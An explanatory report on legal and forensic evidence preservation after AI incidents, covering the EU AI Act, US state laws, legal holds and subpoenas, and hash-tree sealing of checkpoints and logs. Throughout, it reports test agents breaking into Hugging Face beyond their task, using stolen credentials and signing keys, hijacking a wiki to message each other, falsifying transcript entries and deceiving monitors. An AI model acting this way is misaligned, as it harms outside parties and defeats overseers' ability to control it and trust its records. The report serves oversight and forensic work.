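Article 73 of the EU AI Act comes closest to an order to leave evidence untouched. It requires a provider, the company that develops an AI system, to report and investigate serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only ten days after a death and two days after a disruption of critical infrastructure.

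Under paragraph 6 of the official text, the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes "prior to informing the competent authorities". The provider must tell them what it plans to do but doesn't need their permission, so a short message before wiping a disk might be enough.

The wording also covers only changes that are part of an investigation, so a company that wiped a server to restore its service could argue that it was making a repair. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is not binding, would close much of this gap by requiring notice of any change that could harm the assessment. Its examples include configuration changes, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files. Checkpoint rotation would probably count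 too, since it destroys data that investigators need.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems on the EU market. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring (the Act's Annex III), and others because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices or lifts (Annex I). An experimental agent in a hacking test fits neither category, and a model used only in the laboratory is not on the market in the ordinary sense.

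The starting date is complicated. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not postpone the chapter containing Article 73, so on paper the article has applied since August 2, 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so for now the article has almost nothing to apply to. In practice, the duty will probably begin when those rules do:

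| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents; give notice before altering the system (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Build in event logs and keep them for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | The same |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Organizations that use high-risk systems | The same |
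| Track, document and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will escape them, under Article 111, unless their design later changes significantly.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an incident investigation. Agents first wrote to OpenAI's package server on April 20, 2026, and California sued on November 16, almost seven months later. A company that kept its logs for only six months would have lost the earliest entries in October, unless another duty made it keep them. RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* also allows data protection law to set a different period. The logs record events, so keeping them does not preserve the model.

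### General-purpose models and the unreleased model

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. The article (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. A provider could meet this requirement with documents alone and then delete the weights.

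The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a schedule for incident reports, which the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes: a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Companies that sign the code must also keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The code does not require them to keep the model, but their reports must include a root cause analysis, which gives them a practical reason to keep it.

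The EU's AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents, conduct evaluations and request access to frontier models, according to The Next Web. These powers are much less useful if a developer has already deleted the model.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 covers a model that its developer has never released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties may therefore not cover the research model behind most of the July attack.

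Pistillo (2025) sets out the opposing argument in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Under Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into one of its own systems and puts that system into service. A company might do this by giving its engineers an unreleased model as a coding assistant. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. But Recital 97 exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and Pistillo calls the question open.

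The testing exemption looks strong for a model that ran only in hacking tests. The case for coverage would be stronger if OpenAI's staff had also used the research model in their everyday work. OpenAI might have had to report the incident anyway, because some of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and testing a released model arguably falls under that phrase. Even then, the duty would be to report the incident, and the research model could remain outside the rules.

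OpenAI has filed an EU report about another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received the report, and nobody has explained which legal duty the report was meant to meet.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

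California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, clearly applies to unreleased models. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

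The July attack may not have met the law's definition. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior. The attack could qualify because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than escape, but whether it showed enough added risk is debatable.

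SB 53 does not require developers to preserve weights, checkpoints or logs after an incident. Its retention rule requires a developer that redacts a safety document before publishing it to keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could report an incident on time, delete the model immediately afterward and still comply with the law's incident-reporting rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its incident rule likewise does not require them to save the model's state. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Repeating a test also requires the model, but the bill did not require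 developers to keep it.

### When US law imposes a legal hold

A legal hold suspends routine deletion when an organization expects a lawsuit or investigation. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an influential series of rulings from 2003 and 2004, a federal judge in New York held that the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which can be long before anyone sues. For an AI operator, a hold means switching off checkpoint rotation and log expiry for everything likely to be relevant.

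If evidence disappears anyway, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) limits what a federal court can do about it. The rule applies only if the party had a duty to preserve the electronic information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it from another source. The possible consequences then depend on harm and intent:

| What the court finds | What it may do |
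|---|---|
| The loss harmed the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence | Also presume that the evidence was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party |

Even serious carelessness is not enough to justify the harshest penalties. The committee that drafted the rule also explained that it does not demand perfection, and that courts should consider how sophisticated a party is and whether the cost of preservation is proportionate. A wealthy AI company would struggle to argue that a 14 TB checkpoint was too expensive to keep, but it could more plausibly argue this about a whole cluster's memory.

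In 2007, a federal court in California ruled that data held only briefly in a server's main memory counts as electronically stored information, and ordered the file-search site TorrentSpy to begin keeping it. The court did not punish TorrentSpy for failing to keep it earlier. A court would probably also be lenient with an operator that lost its KV cache in an emergency halt, because stopping the harm was urgent and saving the cache is difficult, but the operator would have a weaker excuse for letting its rotation schedule delete checkpoints a week later.

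OpenAI's duty to keep evidence in the July case probably began by July 20, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, because a company that learns its agents have broken into another business should expect legal trouble. If OpenAI then erased the compromised machines' disks without copying them, a court would look at whether copying was practical and whether logs and transcripts could replace the lost data. The need to remove intruders would count in OpenAI's favor and would make it harder to infer that OpenAI meant to hide evidence.

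Separately, anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction faces up to 20 years in prison under section 1519 of the federal criminal code, even if the investigation has not yet begun. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the FBI. Because section 1519 requires an intent to obstruct, deleting weights for safety reasons would not be a crime under it, but a company would want a written record of those reasons from before the deletion.

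### The letter from 15 attorneys general

On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve "all potentially relevant documents, data, and information" about the July attack. They warned that failure to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Although the letter was not a court order, OpenAI could no longer plausibly argue after receiving it that it did not expect litigation.

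The letter lists eleven categories of material:

1. the attack on Hugging Face
2. how OpenAI discovered it
3. the "pre-release model" involved
4. internal reviews and public statements
5. cases in which models used exposed credentials
6. tests that encourage advanced hacking
7. earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models
8. notes that agents left for later versions of themselves
9. safety policies for testing
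10. staff concerns about safeguards
11. staff who were involved or knew about any of this

The third category covers all materials relating "in any way" to the pre-release model. It does not name weights, checkpoints or optimizer state, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide whether it covered them.

The case for including model weights is fairly strong. The letter covers data as well as documents, and weights are data. The federal rule on producing evidence also covers data "stored in any medium". It would be odd for a request about a model to cover every email mentioning it but not the model itself, particularly when the dispute is partly about how the model behaves.

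The opposing argument is that "materials relating to" a model most naturally means records about it. The other categories mostly concern events, policies and people, and the attorneys general could easily have named weights if they wanted them. A literal reading would also cover every checkpoint from every training run that led to the model, which could amount to thousands of terabytes.

A court would probably find that OpenAI had to keep the weights of the checkpoints involved in the attack, because they are unique, relevant and cheap to store. The duty is less certain for optimizer state and the many earlier checkpoints, whose relevance depends on whether anyone intends to investigate the training. An operator in doubt can keep everything for a few weeks and ask the attorneys general to agree on a narrower list. Preserving the weights doesn't oblige the operator to hand them over without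 a separate demand, which it can contest.

### Alabama's subpoena

On August 20, Alabama's attorney general opened a separate investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and ordered OpenAI to produce documents by September 14. CNN's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who promised to share a technical report with the authorities once the company finished its review.

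The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) also requests all materials on the pre-release model without naming weights, but its definitions support a stronger argument for including them. It defines "document" partly by reference to Federal Rule of Evidence 1001, under which a writing consists of "letters, words, numbers, or their equivalent set down in any form", and weights are numbers set down in a file. The subpoena also treats every non-identical version of a document as a separate document and requests all earlier versions, which for a model would mean every surviving checkpoint.

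The subpoena's delivery instructions were written for office files. OpenAI was to turn documents into page images, number every page and put no more than 1,000 images in a folder. At 500 parameters a page, a model with a trillion parameters would fill two billion pages and two million folders. The subpoena makes an exception for audio, video and "other less common but similar data types", which OpenAI should discuss with the state before producing. Model weights would fit best under this exception, although they are not very similar to audio or video.

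Several terms would matter to an operator that has encrypted its checkpoints or wiped its machines:

- OpenAI must not destroy any potentially relevant document, and must notify the state immediately of any loss.
- For each document that no longer exists, it must identify who destroyed it, when, how and why.
- It must supply any passwords needed to open the electronic files it produces.
- Whoever compiles the response must swear that the files are authentic and that nobody has falsified or altered them.

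The password requirement conflicts with the key-sharing arrangements in the previous section because the state would receive both the files and the means to open them. OpenAI would have good reason to offer supervised access to the model instead. The sworn statement is also difficult because agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts, which a careful employee would disclose when swearing that the files are genuine.

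The demand to account for destroyed documents is the most useful term for investigators. An operator could answer it easily if it had logged each machine it wiped, when, and why; otherwise it would have to reconstruct the cleanup from memory.

### California's lawsuit

California served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of breaking the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of money improperly obtained, and any profits from the violations. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the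 company lost control of agents during testing but made only 27 public.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

The lawsuit makes the model more clearly relevant as evidence, because Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed models that ignore instructions, cheat and deceive their monitors. The parties can establish what the company knew from alerts, incident notes and emails. But experts may need to run the research model if the parties dispute how often it behaves as alleged or whether the new safeguards prevent that behavior.

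Because the case is in a state court, California's rules on lost evidence apply instead of Rule 37(e). State law protects a party whose computer system deleted data in routine, good-faith operation, but a California appeals court held in 2023 that this protection ends once litigation is probable or likely. Automatic checkpoint rotation would therefore have been defensible in June but much harder to defend in August.

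If a company under a legal hold concludes that a model is too dangerous to keep, it would be unwise to delete the model on its own authority. It can notify the other parties, offer them a chance to test the model first, and ask the court to approve the deletion or order safer storage. No court appears to have ruled on such a request for a frontier model.

### Privacy and the ChatGPT log order

Legal holds can also force a company to keep data it has promised users it will delete. In *The New York Times'* copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, the newspaper and other publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might contain copies of their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

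OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered hundreds of millions of people unconnected to the case, but not business customers who were on the Enterprise plan or had a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The company moved the data to separate storage that only a small legal and security team could access.

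The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and Judge Wang approved the agreement in October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion of new chats from September 26, 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue saving those from accounts the publishers had flagged. The parties then disputed access to the logs, and Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

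The courts therefore accepted a very broad hold at first, while nobody knew which logs mattered, and the parties narrowed it about four months later. After a halt, an operator can likewise save broadly, seal the data, and quickly agree on which accounts, servers and dates to keep. How much a hold intrudes on privacy also depends on what the operator stopped. ExploitGym transcripts contain mostly the agents' own work, although agents may have copied other people's files. An operator that halted a public chatbot would be left with the conversations of a great many users.

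### How aviation preserves wreckage

The US rule on aircraft accidents, 49 CFR 830.10, is much more direct than any of the AI laws. An operator must preserve the wreckage, cargo, mail, flight recordings and maintenance records, as far as possible, until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. Until then, nobody may move the wreckage except as far as necessary:

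- to remove people who are injured or trapped
- to protect the wreckage from further damage
- to protect the public from injury

After an aircraft accident, anyone who has to move the wreckage must, if possible, first record its original position and condition with sketches, notes and photographs. The operator must also keep its internal documents about the accident until the US National Transportation Safety Board permits otherwise.

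This rule avoids the main weaknesses of the AI rules. The duty begins with the event, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and covers the physical object as well as documents about it. The rule also lists in advance the permitted reasons for disturbing evidence, so rescuers don't have to consult a lawyer.

Evidence can be lost despite a legal duty to keep it if nobody stops automatic deletion. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio and continued to run after the plane landed, so it recorded over the accident. Congress later required recorders that keep 25 hours. A checkpoint folder that keeps only the latest two saves can lose evidence in the same way.

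The comparison has limits because a preserved checkpoint, unlike aircraft wreckage, can be stolen and used as well as the original. The NTSB also has its own investigators and decades of experience, and no agency has a comparable record with frontier models. Federal law prevents parties from using the NTSB's accident reports in civil suits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to cooperate, although the underlying facts can still be used against them. OpenAI, by contrast, has had to explain itself to officials who were considering whether to sue it.

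### What a license for a large compute facility could require

The terms below are modeled on the aviation rule, and no government has adopted or proposed them in this form. They assume that a government licenses very large data centers and can attach conditions to the licenses.

| Term | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A workload reaches outside systems without permission, gains administrator rights it was not given, or disables its monitoring; or staff halt it because of dangerous behavior |
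| Within 5 minutes of the halt | Switch off automatic deletion, checkpoint rotation and automatic restart |
| Within 1 hour | Begin saving weights and optimizer state held only in memory; protect all existing checkpoints of the same model |
| Within 24 hours | Notify the regulator; copy transcripts and tool, network and scheduler logs; deliver a signed list of saved items with their hashes |
| Before wiping a machine | Copy its disk, and its memory if practical |
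| Exceptions | Stop continuing harm, protect the evidence from theft or tampering, or protect the public; record what was changed, when and why |
| Retention | Weights and memory until the regulator releases them, with a review every six months; logs and incident records for five years |

The five-minute limit matches Slurm's default for keeping a finished job's record in memory. An hour is enough to save a 14 TB checkpoint even at 10 GB/s. The 24-hour notice follows SB 53's deadline for reporting imminent danger, and the five-year period matches the one in the EU code.

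The exceptions permit an immediate forced kill when agents are attacking someone. They would also have allowed OpenAI to remove the stolen credentials its agents had published. An operator could wipe compromised machines without copying them only if the delay or the copying itself posed a danger, and would have to write down why.

A facility's owner often can't read the memory its customers are using, so the license would have to require the owner to include preservation terms in its contracts and to check, before customers start a large job, that they can meet those terms.

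The duty also needs a way to end, so that dangerous weights don't stay in storage by default. If the regulator doesn't complete a six-month review, the duty to keep the weights could lapse automatically unless a court or another agency still needs them. The operator could then destroy the keys.

A duty triggered only by a halt would also give operators a reason not to halt. Idle GPUs cost money, and the paperwork could expose the company to lawsuits. The list of triggers therefore includes dangerous events, whether or not anyone stops the workload.

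Existing proposals cover parts of this scheme. The preservation clause in the *AI Kill Switch Act* sets no deadline, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires governments to hand over checkpoints from monitored runs only on request. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a legal duty to publish agents' traces, according to The Next Web. Publication would let outsiders check an operator's account without waiting for a subpoena. But traces can contain passwords and attack methods, so investigators would need to receive the full record privately before anyone published a redacted version.

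## Chain of custody for models and logs

A legal hold stops an operator from deleting a checkpoint, but it gives nobody a reason to trust the file. An investigator who relies on a saved model or log has to show that:

- it is the model that ran, or a true record of what happened
- it is complete
- it has not changed since somebody saved it
- the custody record names everyone who has handled it

A perfectly preserved checkpoint may still be the wrong one, and even the correct checkpoint may be missing a server's shards. A signed custody form is not enough on its own. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that people can copy, move or alter digital evidence without leaving a visible trace, unless some mechanism prevents or detects it.

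### What the forensic standards require

ISO/IEC (2012) published the main international standard, numbered 27037, for the people who are first to handle digital evidence. It sets four requirements for their work:

| Requirement | Meaning | Example for a halted AI workload |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | An independent assessor can check what the handlers did | Staff log every command, with its time and operator |
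| Repeatability | The same process gives the same result in the same environment | Hashing a shard twice on one machine gives the same hash |
| Reproducibility | The process gives the same result in a different environment | An outside laboratory gets the same hash on its own machine |
| Justifiability | The handlers can defend their choice of method | Staff write down why they killed the agents before copying memory |

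The standard defines spoliation as "making or allowing" a change that lowers the value of the evidence, and calls deliberate spoliation tampering. This definition is broader than the legal one because it doesn't depend on a duty to keep the evidence. A responder who forgets to switch off checkpoint rotation has allowed spoliation under the standard, even if no one expects a lawsuit.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006) recommends keeping a chain-of-custody log of everyone who held the evidence, what they did and when. It also advises staff to store the evidence securely, examine only copies, and verify that both the original and the copies are intact. Staff who are unsure whether to keep something should generally keep it.

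Hashing a checkpoint easily meets the tests of repeatability and reproducibility, but replaying a model does not, because two runs from the same starting point can differ. Evidence loses much of its value when nobody can repeat or reproduce the result, according to *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019). Investigators can still reproduce how often a behavior occurs. If one laboratory sees an attack in 24 of 25 replays, another should also see it in nearly all of its replays, though the transcripts will differ.

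ISO/IEC 27042 (2015), a companion standard on analysis, advises investigators to record enough detail for independent scrutiny. For a replay, that would include the full prompt, the sampling settings, the serving software version and every run, including failed ones.

Both standards and the NIST guide predate today's AI systems. The 2012 standard lists hard drives, phones, cameras and ordinary networked computers among the devices it covers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the older guidance a useful foundation, but note that it does not describe weights, checkpoints, prompts or records of tool use in any detail.

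### Sealing a checkpoint with a hash tree

For a checkpoint in 1,000 shards, an operator could meet these requirements as follows:

1. Hash each shard while it is still in memory.
2. Combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
3. Write a manifest that lists each shard's name, size, hash, source server and training step.
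4. Sign the root with a key that has never been on the cluster.
5. Send the root to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of the time.
6. Store the manifest, signature and timestamp away from the shards.
7. Lock up the original and analyze only copies.

SHA-256 is a better choice of hash than MD5 or SHA-1, which the 2012 standard gives as examples. Researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash.

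The tree is easier to follow with small numbers. Suppose that each hash is a number from 0 to 96 and that the rule for combining two of them is

combined hash = 3 × left + 5 × right (mod 97)

A real tree joins the two hashes end to end and runs SHA-256 on the result. With four shards, the toy version looks like this:

| | Original | After someone alters shard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of shard 1 | 41 | 41 |
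| Hash of shard 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Hash of shard 3 | 68 | 9 |
| Hash of shard 4 | 26 | 26 |
| Shards 1 and 2 combined | 14 | 14 |
| Shards 3 and 4 combined | 43 | 60 |
| Root | 63 | 51 |

Anyone who wrote down the original root, 63, can tell that the checkpoint has changed. The manifest then shows which shard is different.

The tree also lets an outsider check one shard without having the others. To check the original shard 3, they need only the hash of shard 4 (26) and the combined hash of shards 1 and 2 (14). They hash shard 3 to get 68, combine 68 with 26 to get 43, and combine 14 with 43 to get the root, 63. With 1,000 shards, they would need about ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes.

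A regulator could use a hash tree to check that an operator still has a sealed checkpoint. The operator would build the tree over 1 MB pieces of the encrypted files, and the regulator would ask for 300 pieces chosen at random. Because the pieces are encrypted, the regulator would never see readable weights. If 1% of the pieces were missing or altered, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

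A signature shows that whoever controlled the signing key approved the root. It is worthless as evidence if the agents could reach the key, as they reached signing keys at OpenAI in July. The timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain time, and the outside service receives only 32 bytes, which reveal nothing about the model. Publishing the root somewhere that nobody can quietly edit gives similar protection without relying on a signature. The company Surety began printing hashes in the *New York Times* in 1995 for a similar purpose.

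If the only manifest is stored beside the shards, an intruder can alter a shard, recompute the hash tree and replace the manifest. Comparing the new root hash with a copy stored elsewhere reveals the change.

A valid root hash does not show that the checkpoint is complete. If one server's shards never arrived, the remaining shards would still produce a root hash that passes every later check. The manifest should therefore state how many shards the run's configuration calls for, and someone should load a copy of the checkpoint to confirm that the model works.

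Logs keep growing, so engineers often chain the entries by including in each one the hash of the one before. Deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but removing entries from the end can be detected only if someone outside already has the hash of a removed entry.

The chain of custody should also record who handles the evidence. CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European specification for evidence from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents, has custodians record who holds an item, when and where it changed hands, and its status at each transfer. A checkpoint's record should also cover remote access, because someone can copy the file without removing it. It should list every account that could read the files, every use of the keys, and every decrypted copy and its deletion.

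### What hashing leaves open

A hash can show that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not whether it was tampered with earlier. Hashes of the transcripts that agents had falsified in the July incident would have verified the false entries as unchanged. A hash of OpenAI's copy of the message board could not rule out earlier tampering either, because agents had held administrator credentials for a week before OpenAI made the copy.

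After an event, someone could alter the log undetected until an outsider receives a hash of it. An operator can shorten this period only by hashing logs routinely, before anything goes wrong. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of AI agents, would have each organization involved continuously publish the root hashes of its logs and disclose the contents only under legal process. If a company published a root hash every minute, an intruder would have about a minute to alter a new entry undetected.

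This would also protect trade secrets, because a company could prove that a log entry was genuine without publishing its model. Roots are small enough to keep for decades, but they can't replace the logs. If a company deletes a log after six months, the root can only be used to check a copy that somebody else kept.

The *HANSARD* design also limits what investigators may conclude based on what the operator set up before the incident. Systems with no sealed records get its lowest readiness level, and no later effort can raise it. This rule is a little too strict, since investigators may find good evidence at other companies, but they can't recreate a record that nobody made.

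A changed hash does not show who changed the file, and the cause may be harmless. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026), a security paper, describes records that its authors could reconcile only by allowing for two different line-ending formats. They kept the files as found, alongside clearly labeled reconstructions. Operators could similarly label checkpoints they have converted to another format.

### Connecting the weights to the behavior

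*Beyond Policy Engines* cautions that hashes, inputs, outputs and audit reports do not by themselves prove when or where a program ran. A developer could provide a checkpoint and a transcript, both with valid hashes, even though the transcript came from a different checkpoint.

The simplest safeguard is to record which model is running. When a server loads a model, it can hash the weights and send the hash to a log on another machine, where the workload can add entries but not change them. The log needs its own administrators and passwords, because otherwise agents that take over the cluster's administrator account could rewrite the log too.

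Investigators can compare records from separate sources. Suppose a transcript shows an agent uploading a file at 14:02. The load log should show which weights the server was using, the scheduler's log should show the agent running on it, and the network log should show an upload of about the right size. The receiving company may also have its own record of the upload. To forge the event convincingly, someone would have to alter all of these records consistently. The comparison fails if the records share a source, as when a billing system copies its figures from the scheduler.

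Other companies' records can also fill gaps in the evidence. Staeves and colleagues point out that user data often passes to third parties, who may still have it after the developer has deleted its own copy. If the developer rents its hardware, the owner will also have contracts, payment records and usage logs.

Model signing helps establish where a file came from. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that hashes all of a model's files into one manifest and signs the manifest. Developers mostly sign models they are about to release, but an emergency halt may involve an experimental checkpoint that nobody planned to release. Training software could sign every checkpoint when saving it. Some developers also train a model to memorize an artificial piece of data, which Staeves and colleagues list as a provenance marking. Models derived from the original may keep the marking,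 so it identifies a model family better than a specific checkpoint.

If nobody recorded which weights were running, investigators can feed the transcript back into each saved checkpoint, as they would to check whether a decision was a fluke, and compare the probabilities. Suppose the right checkpoint typically gives each token a probability 1% higher than a sibling does. A single token is almost no help, but over 10,000 tokens the difference multiplies to

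1.01^10,000 ≈ 10^43

Investigators can test which of two checkpoints produced a logged transcript by comparing the probability each assigns to it. A large difference would be overwhelming evidence for the higher-scoring checkpoint over the other, if investigators have the complete prompt and the original settings. However, the test can only compare the checkpoints they have, and the one that ran may not be among them. A dishonest developer could also train a model on the transcript and submit it as the original, and that model might score higher than the real one. A hash of the original checkpoint recorded before the incident would expose the substitution, because the submitted model would not match it.

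Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation" as a more direct solution. This would be a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behavior and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. They describe this as a missing capability, and the EU AI Act does not define it as a forensic mechanism.

A working version could build on the attestation used in confidential computing. The processor would sign a hash of the weights and software when the server starts. The server would then sign a short record of each reply, containing hashes of the request, the reply, the settings and any documents the model had retrieved. The startup hash would not reflect later changes to the weights in memory, such as updates to an adapter that continues to train, so the server would have to rehash the parts that can change at intervals.

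### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and argue that the investigator's access determines what is possible in each phase.

| Access | Typical investigator | What they can preserve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box: weights, training data and training pipeline | The developer | Signed and hashed weights and datasets, checkpoints, and a record of the model's origins | Explaining the findings to a court |
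| Grey box: logs, prompts and configuration, but no weights | A company using another company's model | Dated copies of logs, settings and document stores | The system keeps changing, and its behavior may not repeat |
| Black box: inputs and outputs only | An outside regulator | Transcripts, times, and the model version the provider reports | The provider may change the model without notice |

In the case of the financial assistant, the developer concludes with high confidence that the bad advice came from poisoned training examples, and the firm that deployed the assistant concludes with medium confidence how the advice got through. The regulator has saved only transcripts and version names when it learns that the developer has already updated the model.

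The paper's most useful observation is that the longest-lasting evidence, such as weights and training data, usually stays with the developer, so the people harmed by an incident often have the least access to the evidence that would explain it. Nobody has yet tested the paper's framework on a collection of real investigations.

The levels are a rough guide, as the paper states. The outside investigators of the July incident had more than a thousand transcripts, far more than a typical regulator would have. But they could not query the research model, though even an outsider can query a public model.

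### Getting the evidence into a US court

A US federal court applies different rules to a copied file, an automatic log and an expert's conclusion:

| Evidence | Likely route |
|---|---|
| Copy of a checkpoint or disk | Rule 902(14): a qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes |
| Network or scheduler log | Rule 902(13): a qualified person certifies that the system that made it produces accurate results |
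| Results of a replay, or an opinion about the cause | Rule 702: an expert testifies |
| An AI monitor's verdict, with no expert | No clear rule; proposed Rule 707 would cover it |

The basic test for authenticity is Rule 901(a), which requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party says it is. This standard is low because a judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could find the checkpoint genuine.

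Rules 902(13) and (14), which took effect on December 1, 2017 (Law Journal Newsletters, 2018), let a party establish authenticity with a written certificate instead of a witness. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to object. According to the committee notes in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, matching hashes reliably show that two files are exact duplicates, but a certificate settles only authenticity. A defendant can accept that a copy of a hard drive is exact and still dispute who put the files there. An AI developer could likewise accept that a log is genuine but argue that agents had falsified some of its entries.

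Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. An expert who testifies about a replay should expect questions about whether it used the right weights, how many times it was run, and whether the model detected that it was being tested. If the expert used AI agents to read the transcripts, the other side can ask how often those agents misread them.

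This leaves a gap for AI output offered without an expert witness. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says he thinks the existing rules mostly work, but notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Rule 707 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to such evidence. The rule would probably not cover an ordinary network log, because the log records events and contains no opinion.

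Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad and that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to advance the rule. It rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in most cases. It also planned to consult technology specialists in the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

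The draft is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. Under its explanatory note, they would consider which records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. An operator that had destroyed the model would struggle to answer these questions.

The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes. A party that challenged an item as an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee sees no need for the rule yet. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with such a challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

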